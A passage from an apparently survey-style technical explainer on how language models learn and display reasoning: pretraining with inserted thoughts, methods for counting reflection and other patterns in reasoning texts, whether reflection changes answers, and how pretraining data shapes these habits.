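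The researchers also applied RLP to a partly trained model with 12 billion parameters, Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2. The resulting model scored 61.32 overall, compared with 42.81 for a version that had continued ordinary training. But the RLP model was worse on two mathematics tests, MATH500 (78.68 against 79.95) and AMC23 (57.19 against 70.63). After both models received the same further training on reasoning problems, the RLP model scored higher on both tests.

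On MMLU, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 78.8 with RLP and 54.1 without. The model probably learned to think before answering, and so made better use of the knowledge it already had. Rewards on single tokens in 250 million tokens of text seem unlikely to have taught it enough new knowledge to explain the gain.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen thoughts, a more representative sample than a handful of successes. They report that the thoughts were grammatical and relevant, kept to the style of the text without commenting on it, and anticipated what came next, such as the next algebraic step. They take this as confirmation that the reward suppresses unproductive text. However, their prompt told the model to think briefly about what should come next, match the style and tone of the text, and add no commentary, so the thoughts might have had these qualities without any reward.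 The researchers do not compare them with thoughts from before training.

The printed example is a news item about a contest for school classes to design Christmas ornaments, cut off at "The four winning classes will". In its thought, the model writes that the article is outlining contest logistics and that the next sentence will probably add a detail, such as what the winners receive. That expectation is reasonable, but the text stops mid-sentence, so the next token does not begin a new sentence. The model also comments on the article, despite an instruction in the prompt to avoid doing so.

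### Thoughts from a stronger model

A stronger model can also add the thoughts to text that a weaker model then learns from. In *ToW* (short for "thoughts of words"), Xu, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o only the text before a word on a web page and had it explain what should come next. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, compared each explanation with the real word and classed the word as exactly predictable, roughly predictable or unpredictable.

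In one of their examples, a man meets a film director at noon for a two-hour lunch, and the text then gives the time after which there is no flight to Hong Kong. In its thought, the model adds two hours to noon and concludes that the next word should be "2". Before the director is identified, the model writes only that the identity is unpredictable. A token can be hard to predict because the model has failed to work something out or because the text does not contain enough information, and a thought can help only in the first case.

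To check GPT-4o-mini's classification, the researchers judged 200 thoughts by hand. In about a quarter of them, GPT-4o-mini had accepted the thought as consistent with the real word but the researchers did not. To deal with this noise, they had GPT-4o-mini shorten the thoughts and remove whatever did not lead to the real word, which cut the average length from 67 tokens to 14. GPT-4o-mini knew the real word when it edited the thoughts, so the finished versions are no longer blind guesses.

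The researchers added about 73,000 thoughts to 6,000 web documents and trained five base models on the result. The models' average scores on four reasoning tests were 2.7 to 9.0 points higher than after training on the same documents without thoughts. LLaMA3-8B improved most on GSM8K, from 17.3% to 40.0%, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 13.9% to 11.7% on the same test. On CommonsenseQA, the thoughts helped LLaMA3-8B only when they were shortened. It scored 57.3% with no thoughts, 54.4% with GPT-4o's full reasoning and 64.1% with the short version, even though the full reasoning contained everything in the short one.

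*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) went further by letting the model that writes the thought see the passage the thought should lead up to. The paper treats web text as the compressed result of a longer human thought process, which a model can try to reconstruct. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini two neighbouring pieces of a page and asked it to supply the missing background knowledge and reasoning. In one example, the page explains principal component analysis, a method for summarising data with many variables, and insists that the reader must first centre the data. The inserted thought explains that without centring, the measured variances would be misleading. The page's author may well have had this reason in mind, but GPT-4o-mini wrote the thought afterwards, and it could equally be a textbook reason that never occurred to the author.

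They then trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 480 million tokens of mathematical web text with such thoughts added. It solved 25.4% of MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 5.7% when trained repeatedly on the same pages without thoughts and 19.4% when trained on paraphrases that spelled out the reasoning.

As a control, the researchers separated the thoughts from their passages and mixed them with unrelated text. The MATH score was still 22.4%, so most of the gain on that test came from reading GPT-4o-mini's mathematics, regardless of which passage it belonged to. The link between thoughts and passages mattered much more on GSM8K, where the model scored 33.6% with the link, 20.2% without it and 5.8% with no thoughts.

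Letting the writer see the passage makes high scores easy to get, since a thought that simply copies the passage makes it almost certain. Ruan and colleagues address this problem in a second set of experiments, in which TinyLlama writes its own thoughts after a short period of training on GPT-4o-mini's. For each passage it writes four candidates, and the researchers pick one at random with chances proportional to

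p(thought) × p(passage | thought) / q(thought | passage)

Here p(thought) is the probability that the model writes the thought before seeing the passage, and q(thought | passage) is the probability that it writes the thought after seeing it. Suppose a thought copied from the passage gives the passage a probability of 0.9, but the model would write that thought with probability 0.001 before seeing the passage and 0.2 after. Its weight is 0.0045. A thought that supplies useful background might give the passage a probability of only 0.3, but the model would write it with probability 0.02 before and 0.05 after. Its weight is 0.12, about 27 times as high. The formula gives more weight to thoughts that someone could plausibly have had before writing the passage.

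The model then trains on the chosen thoughts and writes new ones. Its MATH scores rose for three rounds, and its predictions of unseen pages improved for four. Some thoughts from early rounds contained mistakes that later rounds corrected, so even imperfect thoughts were useful for training. When the model answered GSM8K questions using worked examples in the prompt, its scores fell over the rounds but stayed above those of models trained without thoughts. The researchers suspect that training on so much mathematical text weakened the model's grasp of everyday language.

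### Thinking before and after a passage

Most of these rewards depend on the exact words of the page, even though a good thought might lead to the same idea in other words. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) address this in part of *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* by replacing word-by-word scoring with a judge. A large model first inserts thoughts into web text, and a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, learns to imitate them. The smaller model then reads the start of a passage, writes a thought and continues the text. The judge, another language model, ignores the thought, compares the continuation with the original and gives a reward of 1 if they match well enough.

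After a final stage of training on mathematics problems, the model trained with the judge averaged 38.4% on five reasoning tests. The average was 34.8% for a model trained only to imitate thoughts before that stage, 16.5% for one trained on plain web text instead, and 12.0% for one that went straight to the mathematics problems. During the training with the judge, the thoughts grew longer as the rewards rose.

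Qwen3-8B, a stronger starting model, had more mixed results. Imitating the inserted thoughts lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 90.7% to 63.9%. Training with the judge brought it back to 89.1%, though its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 38.8% to 42.5%. This fits the expectation that the same thoughts help a better predictor less.

Tan and colleagues also trained models to think after a passage. The model writes an answer or a piece of text, then critiques it and ends with a verdict on whether it is safe or correct. At first the model imitates critiques from a stronger judge. In later stages, where a rule can check the answer, it earns a reward for a correct verdict. In the safety experiments, the model's verdicts matched a much larger judge's about 89% of the time after roughly 100 training steps. When the model used its own verdicts to choose among eight attempts, 98.2%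 of the chosen texts were safe, compared with 99.4% when the larger judge chose.

Models that had practised writing critiques scored an average of 4.7 points higher across four mathematics tests, even before anyone used the critiques to select answers. Each critique came after the answer and couldn't have helped produce it, so the practice must have changed the network in a way that improves its first attempt. Training on thoughts may do the same, so a higher score after such training does not show that the model relies on the thoughts it writes during the test.

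### What a gain in prediction says about a thought

Measuring information gain directly avoids this problem if the same network predicts the next token both with and without the thought. The two predictions then differ only in whether the thought is present, so a higher probability for the next token shows that the thought had an effect.

A thought's effect on prediction depends on how the model uses it as well as on its content. In *Quiet-STaR*, a thought that would allow perfect prediction has no effect if the mixing head gives it a weight of zero. A low gain may therefore mean only that the model has not yet learned to use its thoughts, even if they look sensible to a person.

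The gain also doesn't show which words in the thought caused it. In the magnesium example, the useful part could be the equation, the phrase about the reaction that forms magnesium nitride, or another mention of the metal. To find out, one would have to delete the equation or replace it with a false one, then measure the probability again. A false equation might work just as well if it kept the model on the subject of chemical reactions, just as a thought that names the wrong theorem can still make the word "theorem" more likely.

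A model's thought about a web page can also be, at best, good evidence about why the next word was chosen, because a person chose it, often years before the model existed. The thought might explain the model's own prediction, but only if the model used it in the way its words suggest, and rewarding the model for predicting the page doesn't test whether it did.

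## Recurring patterns and how they are counted

A model writes differently when reasoning about the next word of a web page than when solving maths problems. Researchers measure such differences over many texts with three methods, each prone to different errors: counting marker words such as "wait" and "alternatively", having people or another model label each sentence, and using an algorithm to group the sentences without preset labels.

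### Counting marker words

Dong and colleagues, who trained a model to reason before guessing the next token, sorted marker words into six groups.

| Pattern | What it should capture | Some of the words |
|---|---|---|
| Transition | switching strategy | alternatively, think differently |
| Reflection | checking earlier work | wait, looking back, initial answer |
| Breakdown | splitting up the problem | break down |
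| Hypothesis | proposing something to test | probably, something like |
| Divergent thinking | exploring possibilities | etc., either, otherwise, options |
| Deduction | drawing a conclusion | finally, logically, consequently |

The study compared 200 texts in which the trained model reasoned about the next token with 200 in which the starting model solved problems, all from the same collection of competition mathematics. It measured the share of texts in each set that contained words from each group. Hypothesis words were 161.8% more common in the next-token texts, or about 2.6 times as common, and deduction words were 26.2% more common. Breakdown words were more common in the solutions. This makes sense because a problem has parts to work through, while guessing the next word mostly requires proposing candidates. But the two sets of texts also come from different models, so the training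 may account for some of the difference. The prompt also asked for the "most probable next token", which may have encouraged the word "probably".

The sample texts are formulaic. In the thought about vector length, new guesses open with "But perhaps", "Wait, perhaps" and "Alternatively, perhaps". In another, about comparing fractions, the guesses are a second fraction, a backslash, another multiplication sign and finally "4".

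The vector text also shows how keyword counts can be wrong. "Wait" counts as reflection, but here it introduces another guess without any checking. The "etc." at the end of a list of possible next words counts as divergent thinking. The phrase "the next part is likely going to be" is clearly a hypothesis, but "likely" is not on the keyword list. A model can also correct itself without any marker word, as in "that leaves 9 eggs, not 12". A longer text is more likely to contain any given word at least once.

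### Labelling each sentence

People can label a sentence by its meaning. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses eight labels for steps, such as planning, reasoning and reflection, and 14 for the links between steps, such as "verify" and "backtrack". The researchers split any sentence that serves two purposes, like "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check." Four of them labelled 31 texts by hand, with two people on each text. Their agreement on steps was 0.89, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. They disagreed most often over whether a step was reasoning or something else. For example, one annotator labelled a sentence that proposed using the midpoint formula as reasoning, and another as planning.

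Other teams have reported lower agreement. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.29 on texts from reasoning models and 0.15 on texts from other models. A revised labelling scheme raised these figures to 0.48 and 0.19. Kappa also corrects for chance. If two annotators each call 90% of sentences calculations, they will agree on 82% of sentences even when they label at random, so an actual agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5. Agreement in *ReasoningFlow* may have been high partly because the annotators had worked on the scheme themselves.

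Labelling by hand is slow, so most large studies use a model. Lee and colleagues had Gemini models label 1,260 texts with about 248,000 steps. Against the hand-made labels, the models scored 0.87 on steps and 0.65 on links (1 is perfect), so claims about how steps connect rest on less accurate labels than claims about the types of steps. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) also uses eight labels, and GPT-5 matched the majority human label on 64 of 84 passages. *BiasTrace* (2026) dropped two labels, "Missing Logic" and "Unresolved", because the model's agreement with human annotators was low (kappa below 0.3). Both labels concern something absent from the text, which may be harder to spot.

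Labelling errors distort totals less when they cancel out. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models evaluate sources, a person and a model each labelled the same 100 reasoning texts. For 19 texts, they disagreed about whether the reasoning questioned the source, but 11 disagreements went one way and 8 the other, so their totals differed by only three. The model labelled 79 texts as deferring to the source, while the person labelled 54. The model applied a looser definition of deferring, so labelling more texts would not correct the difference.

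### Clustering without preset labels

A fixed list of labels covers only the patterns its designers thought of. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by starting from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each input from a few components out of a limited set. Sentences that rely on the same component form a cluster. A language model read 100 of the sentences that activated the component most strongly, plus 100 random ones from the same cluster, then named the cluster.

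The researchers still have to choose the number of components and the layer of the network. They tried between 5 and 50 components and had a language model help score the results, for example by testing whether it could sort sentences correctly using only the components' names and descriptions. Scores rose with more components but levelled off at around 10 to 20. The final lists have between 5 and 15, so the method does not reveal a natural number of reasoning patterns.

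The clusters are at least stable. Across five training runs of one autoencoder from different random starting points, 93.3% of the components matched, compared with about 30% for much larger autoencoders in earlier work. In a check on one model, 14 of 15 categories matched a label that a person had written. Stability rules out random noise, but a stable cluster could still reflect a topic or a turn of phrase, even if its name makes it sound like a mental operation. Averaging over a sentence also blurs cases like the sentence about x and 17, which both states a result and plans a check.

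*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders and assumes that each basic behaviour corresponds to one direction in the space of activations. If a behaviour involves several directions, the method might split it into several clusters.

### The shape of a long reasoning text

Researchers can also use labels to describe how a whole text unfolds. The best-known description is in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, by Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025). They read texts by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, wrote rules for dividing them into stages, and had GPT-4o apply the rules to 400 texts, which they then inspected. The texts came from four tasks: mathematics, questions with misleading context, grammatically confusing sentences and harmful requests.

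One example is a GSM8K problem about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. In the "problem definition", DeepSeek-R1 restates the problem and identifies the total as the quantity to find. In the "bloom cycle", it splits the problem into parts and reaches a first answer, 3 bolts. It then goes through several "reconstruction cycles", in which it tests other readings of "half that much", such as half of the total, and returns to 3 each time. In the "final decision", which ends the text, it writes that it is confident and gives the answer.

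The bloom cycle is usually the longest. Problem definitions and final decisions are about the same length across tasks, so most of the difference in length between tasks comes from the reconstruction cycles. These tend to get shorter as the text goes on, with an occasional long one.

In a harder problem, DeepSeek-R1 has to work out how many ways eight people can sit around a table if three of them want to sit together. It quickly finds the correct answer, 720. It then tries fixing one person's seat and gets 240, returns to the same idea in the 13th cycle, abandons an incomplete formula in the 18th and reaches 480 in the 20th. Marjanović and colleagues call a long cycle with a new approach a "rebloom", and a return to an idea the model has already examined "rumination".

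One study measured rumination by how often five-word sequences recur within a text, and found more rumination and less varied vocabulary on harder maths problems. But harder problems usually lead to longer texts, where words and phrases tend to recur anyway, so length alone may explain part of the trend.

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes several alternatives to this sequence of stages. Some researchers draw the text as a tree of attempts, or as a graph in which similar steps share a point. In such graphs, reasoning models loop back more often than base models do. Other researchers look for particular habits, such as the four Gandhi and colleagues identified: verifying, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal.

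Whether two models reason alike can depend on how their reasoning is described. Marjanović and colleagues found that Qwen3 follows a process similar to DeepSeek-R1's, but that OpenAI's gpt-oss has a very different pattern. Lee and colleagues counted short combinations, such as a reasoning step followed by a plan to verify it, and found that gpt-oss, DeepSeek-R1 and a third reasoning model, QwQ, resembled one another more than two ordinary models did. Both findings can hold because texts can arrange similar short combinations into different overall patterns.

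### What the first word of a step signals

DeepSeek-R1's reconstruction cycles often begin with "Wait" or "Alternatively". In *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*, Ling, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how closely such opening words correspond to the kind of step that follows. They took reasoning texts by a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, split them at blank lines and had DeepSeek-V3 label each step as a statement, a summary, a reflection or a divergence (an attempt at something different). "Wait" consistently came before reflections, and "Then" mostly came before statements. But if DeepSeek-V3 could see the opening word, its labels may reflect that word as much as the content of the step.

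Experiments that change the opening of each step give more convincing evidence. Ling and colleagues had a larger model write only the first token of each step and a smaller model write the rest. The larger model supplied 2.9% of the tokens, and average accuracy rose by 6.2%. When they instead chose the opening words at random, accuracy fell by an average of 3.0 percentage points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4.3 for a 7-billion-parameter one. So the first word seems to influence the rest of the step as well as indicate what kind of step it is. But a step that begins with "Wait" and reads like a check may still change nothing.

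### Whether reflection changes the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what reasoning models write after reaching an answer. They collected 3,427 reasoning texts from each of eight models, on five sets of maths problems. Another model marked every place where a text arrived at a candidate answer, and people who checked 426 of these marks judged 94% of them correct. Kang and colleagues define a reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next, so they identify reflections by position rather than by marker words.

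More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

A model's checks can be useful even if they usually confirm its first answer. If 80% of a model's first answers are right, a perfect checker would confirm 80% of them. The results after a wrong answer are more informative. In small models that Kang and colleagues trained themselves, the candidate following a wrong one was right only about 4% to 6% of the time. However, a text can contain many reflections and needs only one successful correction. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, its average accuracy fell from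 84.7% to 80.9%. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, it fell from 70.8% to 65.0%. Mistakes by the program that detected the answers may explain some of the loss. Even so, reflections seem to matter more on hard problems than one would expect from the figure of 2%.

Kang and colleagues then asked why training on texts full of reflections improves models. They took texts in which the correct answer appeared more than six times, cut them off at each of the first six candidate answers, and had the original model finish each one. This gave six training sets with the same number of tokens. The set with the most reflections covered 3,405 problems, compared with 6,754 for the set with the fewest.

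Two ordinary models scored on average 4.05 percentage points higher when trained on the six-answer texts than when trained on the one-answer texts. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and reflections for only 0.3, even though the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per problem. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer texts show several routes to the same solution, which helps a model find one the first time. Tan and colleagues saw a similar effect when models practiced writing critiques.

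Kang and colleagues also varied the share of training texts in which a reflection fixed a mistake, from none to all. Models trained on a larger share were no better at correcting themselves. So reflections can be useful training material even when they don't teach a model to correct its mistakes.

Their definition leaves out checks that happen before the first candidate answer. Lee and colleagues found about 19 of these per text, compared with 6 checks of a whole solution. In one chemistry text, the model gives the mass of a group of atoms as "16 + 13 = 31?", then writes "Wait", redoes the sum and correctly gets 45. Where a model explicitly corrected a step, a judge model rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements as correct. The replacements were also more likely to feed into a correct final answer (20% compared with 5%), though most of the steps they replaced were already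 correct in the judge's view.

Expressions of confidence and doubt also give some indication of whether a step is correct. On mathematics and science problems, 78.1% of the steps that a reasoning model approved of were correct, compared with 66.2% of those it was unsure about and 45.6% of those it rejected or doubted. A reader could use such remarks to decide where to look for errors, though many of the doubted steps would be correct.

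Hu and colleagues describe a dispute between researchers who think reflection keeps reasoning from collapsing and others who consider it superficial. Part of the disagreement may come from what each group counts as reflection. Passages that review a finished answer seldom change it, while small corrections made during the reasoning often improve a step.

### Reflection words with thinking turned off

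The Qwen3 models can answer with or without a separate stage of reasoning. When a user turns thinking off, the software puts an empty reasoning block at the start of the answer, and the model goes straight to its reply. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models in this mode by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. They tested the models on 90 AIME problems and counted words and phrases such as "wait", "hmm", "actually" and "let me check".

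The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, went from 1.3 to 13.0 reflection words per answer, and its accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. Its answers also grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, but that explains only part of the increase in reflection words, which became nearly four times as frequent per token. The smaller models changed in the same direction. With thinking turned on, the original models use about 120 to 130 reflection words per answer.

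Zhu and colleagues call this "thinking leakage". They argue that the training largely reactivated a way of reasoning the model already had. As evidence, they multiplied the change that training had made to the model's parameters, and some of the resulting models wrote the marker that closes a block of reasoning without ever having opened one. The marker appeared about 91% of the way through the answer, almost exactly where it appears when thinking is on. Among answers to the same question, correct ones also resembled the thinking mode slightly more than wrong ones, which may be why a reward for correct answers pushed the model toward that mode.

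The researchers also steered the original model by adding, at various strengths, the average difference between its activations in the two modes. The table shows that the number of reflection words is only loosely related to accuracy in the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Version of the model | Reflection words per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, thinking off | 1.3 | 17% |
| Trained, thinking off | 13.0 | 43% |
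| Original, thinking off, steered at half strength | 12.4 | 29% |
| Trained change multiplied by 3, thinking off | 120.5 | 72% |
| Trained change multiplied by 5, thinking off | 464.5 | 42% |
| Original, thinking on | about 120–130 | 74% |

The steered model uses almost as many reflection words as the trained one but solves fewer problems. The size of the gap is uncertain because there was only one attempt at each of the 90 problems. Multiplying the trained change by 5 produces 36 times as many reflection words as the trained model uses, with about the same accuracy, but only 34% of those answers finished within the 32,768-token limit.

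If these words are signs of reasoning, the study implies that a model's visible reply may still contain a good deal of reasoning when thinking is turned off, so that setting alone doesn't provide a control without reasoning. A rise in reflection words after training is also poor evidence that the model has learned to check its work, since it may only have returned to an old way of writing.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced a small part of the trained model's activations with the values from the original model. This removed 75% of the gain in accuracy and cut reflection words from 13.0 to 3.9 per answer. The words and the gain therefore seem to have a common cause inside the network, so they would rise and fall together even if writing "wait" did not improve accuracy.

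## What the patterns owe to pretraining data

A model can return only to a way of writing it has already learned, and a base model learns only from the text it trains to predict. Sometimes a single answer shows what kind of document the model learned from.

### Web pages inside the answers

The appendix to *Quiet-STaR* prints five answers to the ducks problem from each of three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a copy trained further on OpenWebMath's mathematical web pages, and a copy that learned to insert thoughts. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step."

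One answer from the OpenWebMath copy turns into a classroom dialogue. Someone asks "does anyone have any thoughts?", and a speaker labelled M, apparently the teacher, asks what 2 times 5 is. A speaker labelled A replies "Ten". The speakers work out that 9 eggs remain, subtract 1 for no clear reason, change the subject to someone's weight loss and never settle on an answer. In the attempt with the "Show Solution" button, the model first gets 10 dollars and tries to convert it to a fraction. After the button, it writes a tag that opens a hidden answer, as on a homework site. In a third attempt, the model refers to "the worksheet below", which doesn't exist, and concludes that Janet makes 1,150 dollars a day.

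The base model does this too, though less often. While working out an answer of 720 dollars, it explains what happens when "moving from the top line to the second line" of a derivation that it never wrote. Its training data presumably included many pages where a comment like this follows a displayed calculation.

The copy with inserted thoughts writes short, plain statements such as "This is the total number of eggs." Four of its five answers reach 18 dollars, compared with one of five for each of the other two versions. The fifth states six times that the number of eggs for sale is 16 − 3 − 4 but never does the subtraction. One of the correct answers contains the irrelevant sum 3 + 4 + 16 = 23 and the claim that Janet sells all 16 eggs, just before it gets 9.

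Five answers from each model to one question can't establish which model is better. If five correct answers fell at random among the ten attempts, a split of 4 to 1 or wider would occur about 21% of the time. But a single "Show Solution" button is enough to show that the model learned the format of a web page along with the mathematics, since the question gave it no reason to include a button.

### Facts that don't share a page

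Web text may also explain why writing out steps helps at all. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, start from the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia pages about countries name the capital, and pages about cities describe the climate, but a page about a country seldom describes the climate of its capital. A model trained on such pages gets plenty of practice at going from France to Paris and from Paris to an oceanic climate, and very little at making the whole jump. If it first writes that the capital is Paris, it replaces one unfamiliar inference with two familiar ones. In symbols,

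P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of the intermediate fact B. The formula holds if A says nothing more about C once B is known.

Prystawski and colleagues prove a version of this for a chain of variables in which the training data only ever show neighbours together. Their idealised model lowers its cross-entropy but is also pushed towards giving all n possible values the same probability. For two variables that it has never seen together, only the push towards equal probabilities applies, so its direct estimate is 1/n. If it goes through the variables in between, its estimate is λp + (1 − λ)/n, where p is the true probability and λ lies between 0 and 1. With two possible values, p = 0.9 and λ = 0.6, the direct estimate is 0.5 and the stepwise estimate is 0.74. They call the advantage of the stepwise estimate the "reasoning gap".

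To see whether real networks behave this way, the researchers created ten artificial worlds, each with 100 variables that could be 0 or 1 and random links through which some variables influenced others. Each training sample gave the values of only a small neighbourhood of linked variables, in lines such as "X42=1", and 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared together. The researchers trained a small language model from scratch on each world, then had it estimate the probability of one variable in such a pair given the value of the other.

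The models did much better when they first wrote values for other variables, and the variables they chose themselves worked about as well as the ideal steps picked by the researchers. Irrelevant steps didn't help. Steps also didn't help much when each training sample contained nearly all the variables, or when the samples grouped together variables that had little influence on one another. Training on small, overlapping groups of closely related variables also made learning faster. A model trained on complete samples, with no pairs held back, needed more than three times as much training to predict directly as accurately as the models that worked in steps.

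For strongly related pairs that did appear together in the neighbourhoods, the direct predictions were almost perfect. A model might also solve the ducks problem without written steps if it has often seen the problem next to its answer. The experiment doesn't measure how much of the benefit of written steps in a large model comes from joining facts that never appeared together in its training data. Steps can also help for a different reason. GPT-4 needs them for long multiplication largely because the calculation is too much work for one run.

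### Tracing answers back to documents

If a model answers a question by recalling a page, that page should strongly influence the answer. Deleting the page and retraining the model would measure that influence, but doing this for millions of pages would take too much computation. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) instead used influence functions, which estimate from a model's gradients how much a document raised or lowered the log-probability of a given answer. It scored 5 million documents from the pretraining data of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions, such as (7 − 4) × 7. The answers to the reasoning questions included the written steps.

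The researchers then looked for the correct answer in the 500 most influential documents for each question.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The data did contain some of the reasoning answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search through part of the 5 million documents found the result of at least one step in documents outside the top 500.

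Documents showing how to do the calculation did rank highly. When the question asked for the slope of a line between two points, the top 100 documents included a formula or code for slopes in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger. One was a JavaScript function that works out the equation of a line. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, while different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Programming pages had more influence than their share of the data would suggest, though they were also common among the documents that made correct reasoning less likely.

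Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply procedures learned from many pages. They accept that, given the data, the models could instead depend on rare pages missing from the sample of 5 million documents, but they think this improbable for sums this simple. Their method leaves out the later training that taught the models to follow instructions, and it covers only part of each network. Since the scores concern the probability of the whole written answer, a page could also rank highly because it taught the model how a solution is usually laid out. The researchers found that formatting explained some of the similarity between questions, but less than the procedure did.

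### Reflection before reinforcement learning

The developers of DeepSeek-R1 presented reflection as something that emerged during reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), by Essential AI, tests whether it appears earlier, during pretraining. The researchers took correct reasoning texts, had stronger models introduce small errors that led to a wrong answer, and added the word "Wait," at the end. They gave these altered texts to 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, which are copies saved at different points in its pretraining, and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. After 198 billion tokens of training, a small version continued one of the texts with "we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8."

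In 231 of the 240 combinations of six task sets and 40 checkpoints, the model recovered from an error at least once. That is an easy standard to meet, since the corrupted version of GSM8K alone has 9,070 items. Any correct answer also counts as reflection, even if the model never mentions the error. Such a model might have ignored the corrupted text and worked from the question.

The cases in which the model did point out an error are more informative. They became more common as pretraining went on, and so did correct answers. In a comparison on a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, models recovered from some errors without an added "Wait,". When "Wait," was added and they went on to name an error, they did about as well as when the researchers wrote "Wait, I made a mistake" for them. When they didn't name an error, they did no better than with nothing added.

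The models had more difficulty correcting their own errors. The researchers tested this with questions that every checkpoint of the same size had got wrong, and found at least one successful correction in 154 of the 240 combinations. On GSM8K, the rate at which models wrote that they had made an error rose steadily with the amount of pretraining (a correlation of 0.75), but their accuracy rose much less reliably (0.26). So the models learned to point out their errors before they were good at correcting them. This may partly explain why reflections in finished reasoning models so rarely change the answer.

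The researchers supplied the "Wait," in these experiments. Base models rarely reconsider without such a prompt. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports spontaneous reflection in about 0.6% of answers by Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, to the 500 competition problems of MATH500. That is three answers if the model attempted each problem once. In the paper's example, the eighth item in a numbered list begins "Reconsider the relationship between geometric and arithmetic subsequences".

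They then took texts by a reasoning model made from the same base model, cut them off just before a "wait", and let the base model continue. It now wrote a reflection in 18.6% of cases. They interpret this as a hidden capacity for reflection. But a base model continues any text in the same style, and these texts came from a model that reflects in almost every answer, so part of the increase could be imitation.

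### Qwen, Llama and the Countdown game

Rare habits can still matter if later training can build on them. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) applied the same reinforcement learning to two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started out poor at the game, but Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

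Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already verified, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. To find out whether this caused the difference, the researchers first trained Llama briefly on Countdown solutions that displayed these behaviours. After reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen or better. Solutions with the same behaviours but wrong answers worked just as well. Filler text of the same length did not help, and left Llama at roughly 30% to 35%.

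In the model that had seen all four behaviours, reinforcement learning increased verifying and backtracking, while setting subgoals and working backwards declined. Late in training, Qwen also stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until one worked. A count of verification phrases would have fallen at that point, although the model was still comparing its attempts with the target.

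For a more general test, the researchers used web text. In a sample of 200,000 documents from two mathematical collections, one of them OpenWebMath, backtracking and verification were infrequent. This makes sense, as people usually publish the solution and leave out the failed attempts. The researchers selected OpenWebMath documents that contained the four behaviours and had a larger Qwen model rewrite each one as a question, a thought and an answer. They made a control set the same way from documents with hardly any of the behaviours. Each set had 8.3 million tokens, which is tiny for pretraining.

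Llama matched Qwen at Countdown after further pretraining on the first set and then reinforcement learning. The same procedure with the control set improved it little. Only the training text differed between these two runs, so they provide stronger evidence than a comparison of Qwen with Llama, which differ in many other ways. But the experiment covered only one game and one small model, and backtracking is unusually useful in Countdown, which mostly consists of trying combinations.

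### Making "chicken" a cue for reasoning

Recent base models often learn from more than web pages. Late in pretraining, Olmo-3-7B had a stage called mid-training, with data that included reasoning texts written by other models. Of these texts, 83% begin with "Okay". In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) forced the base model to start its answers with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained by reinforcement learning.

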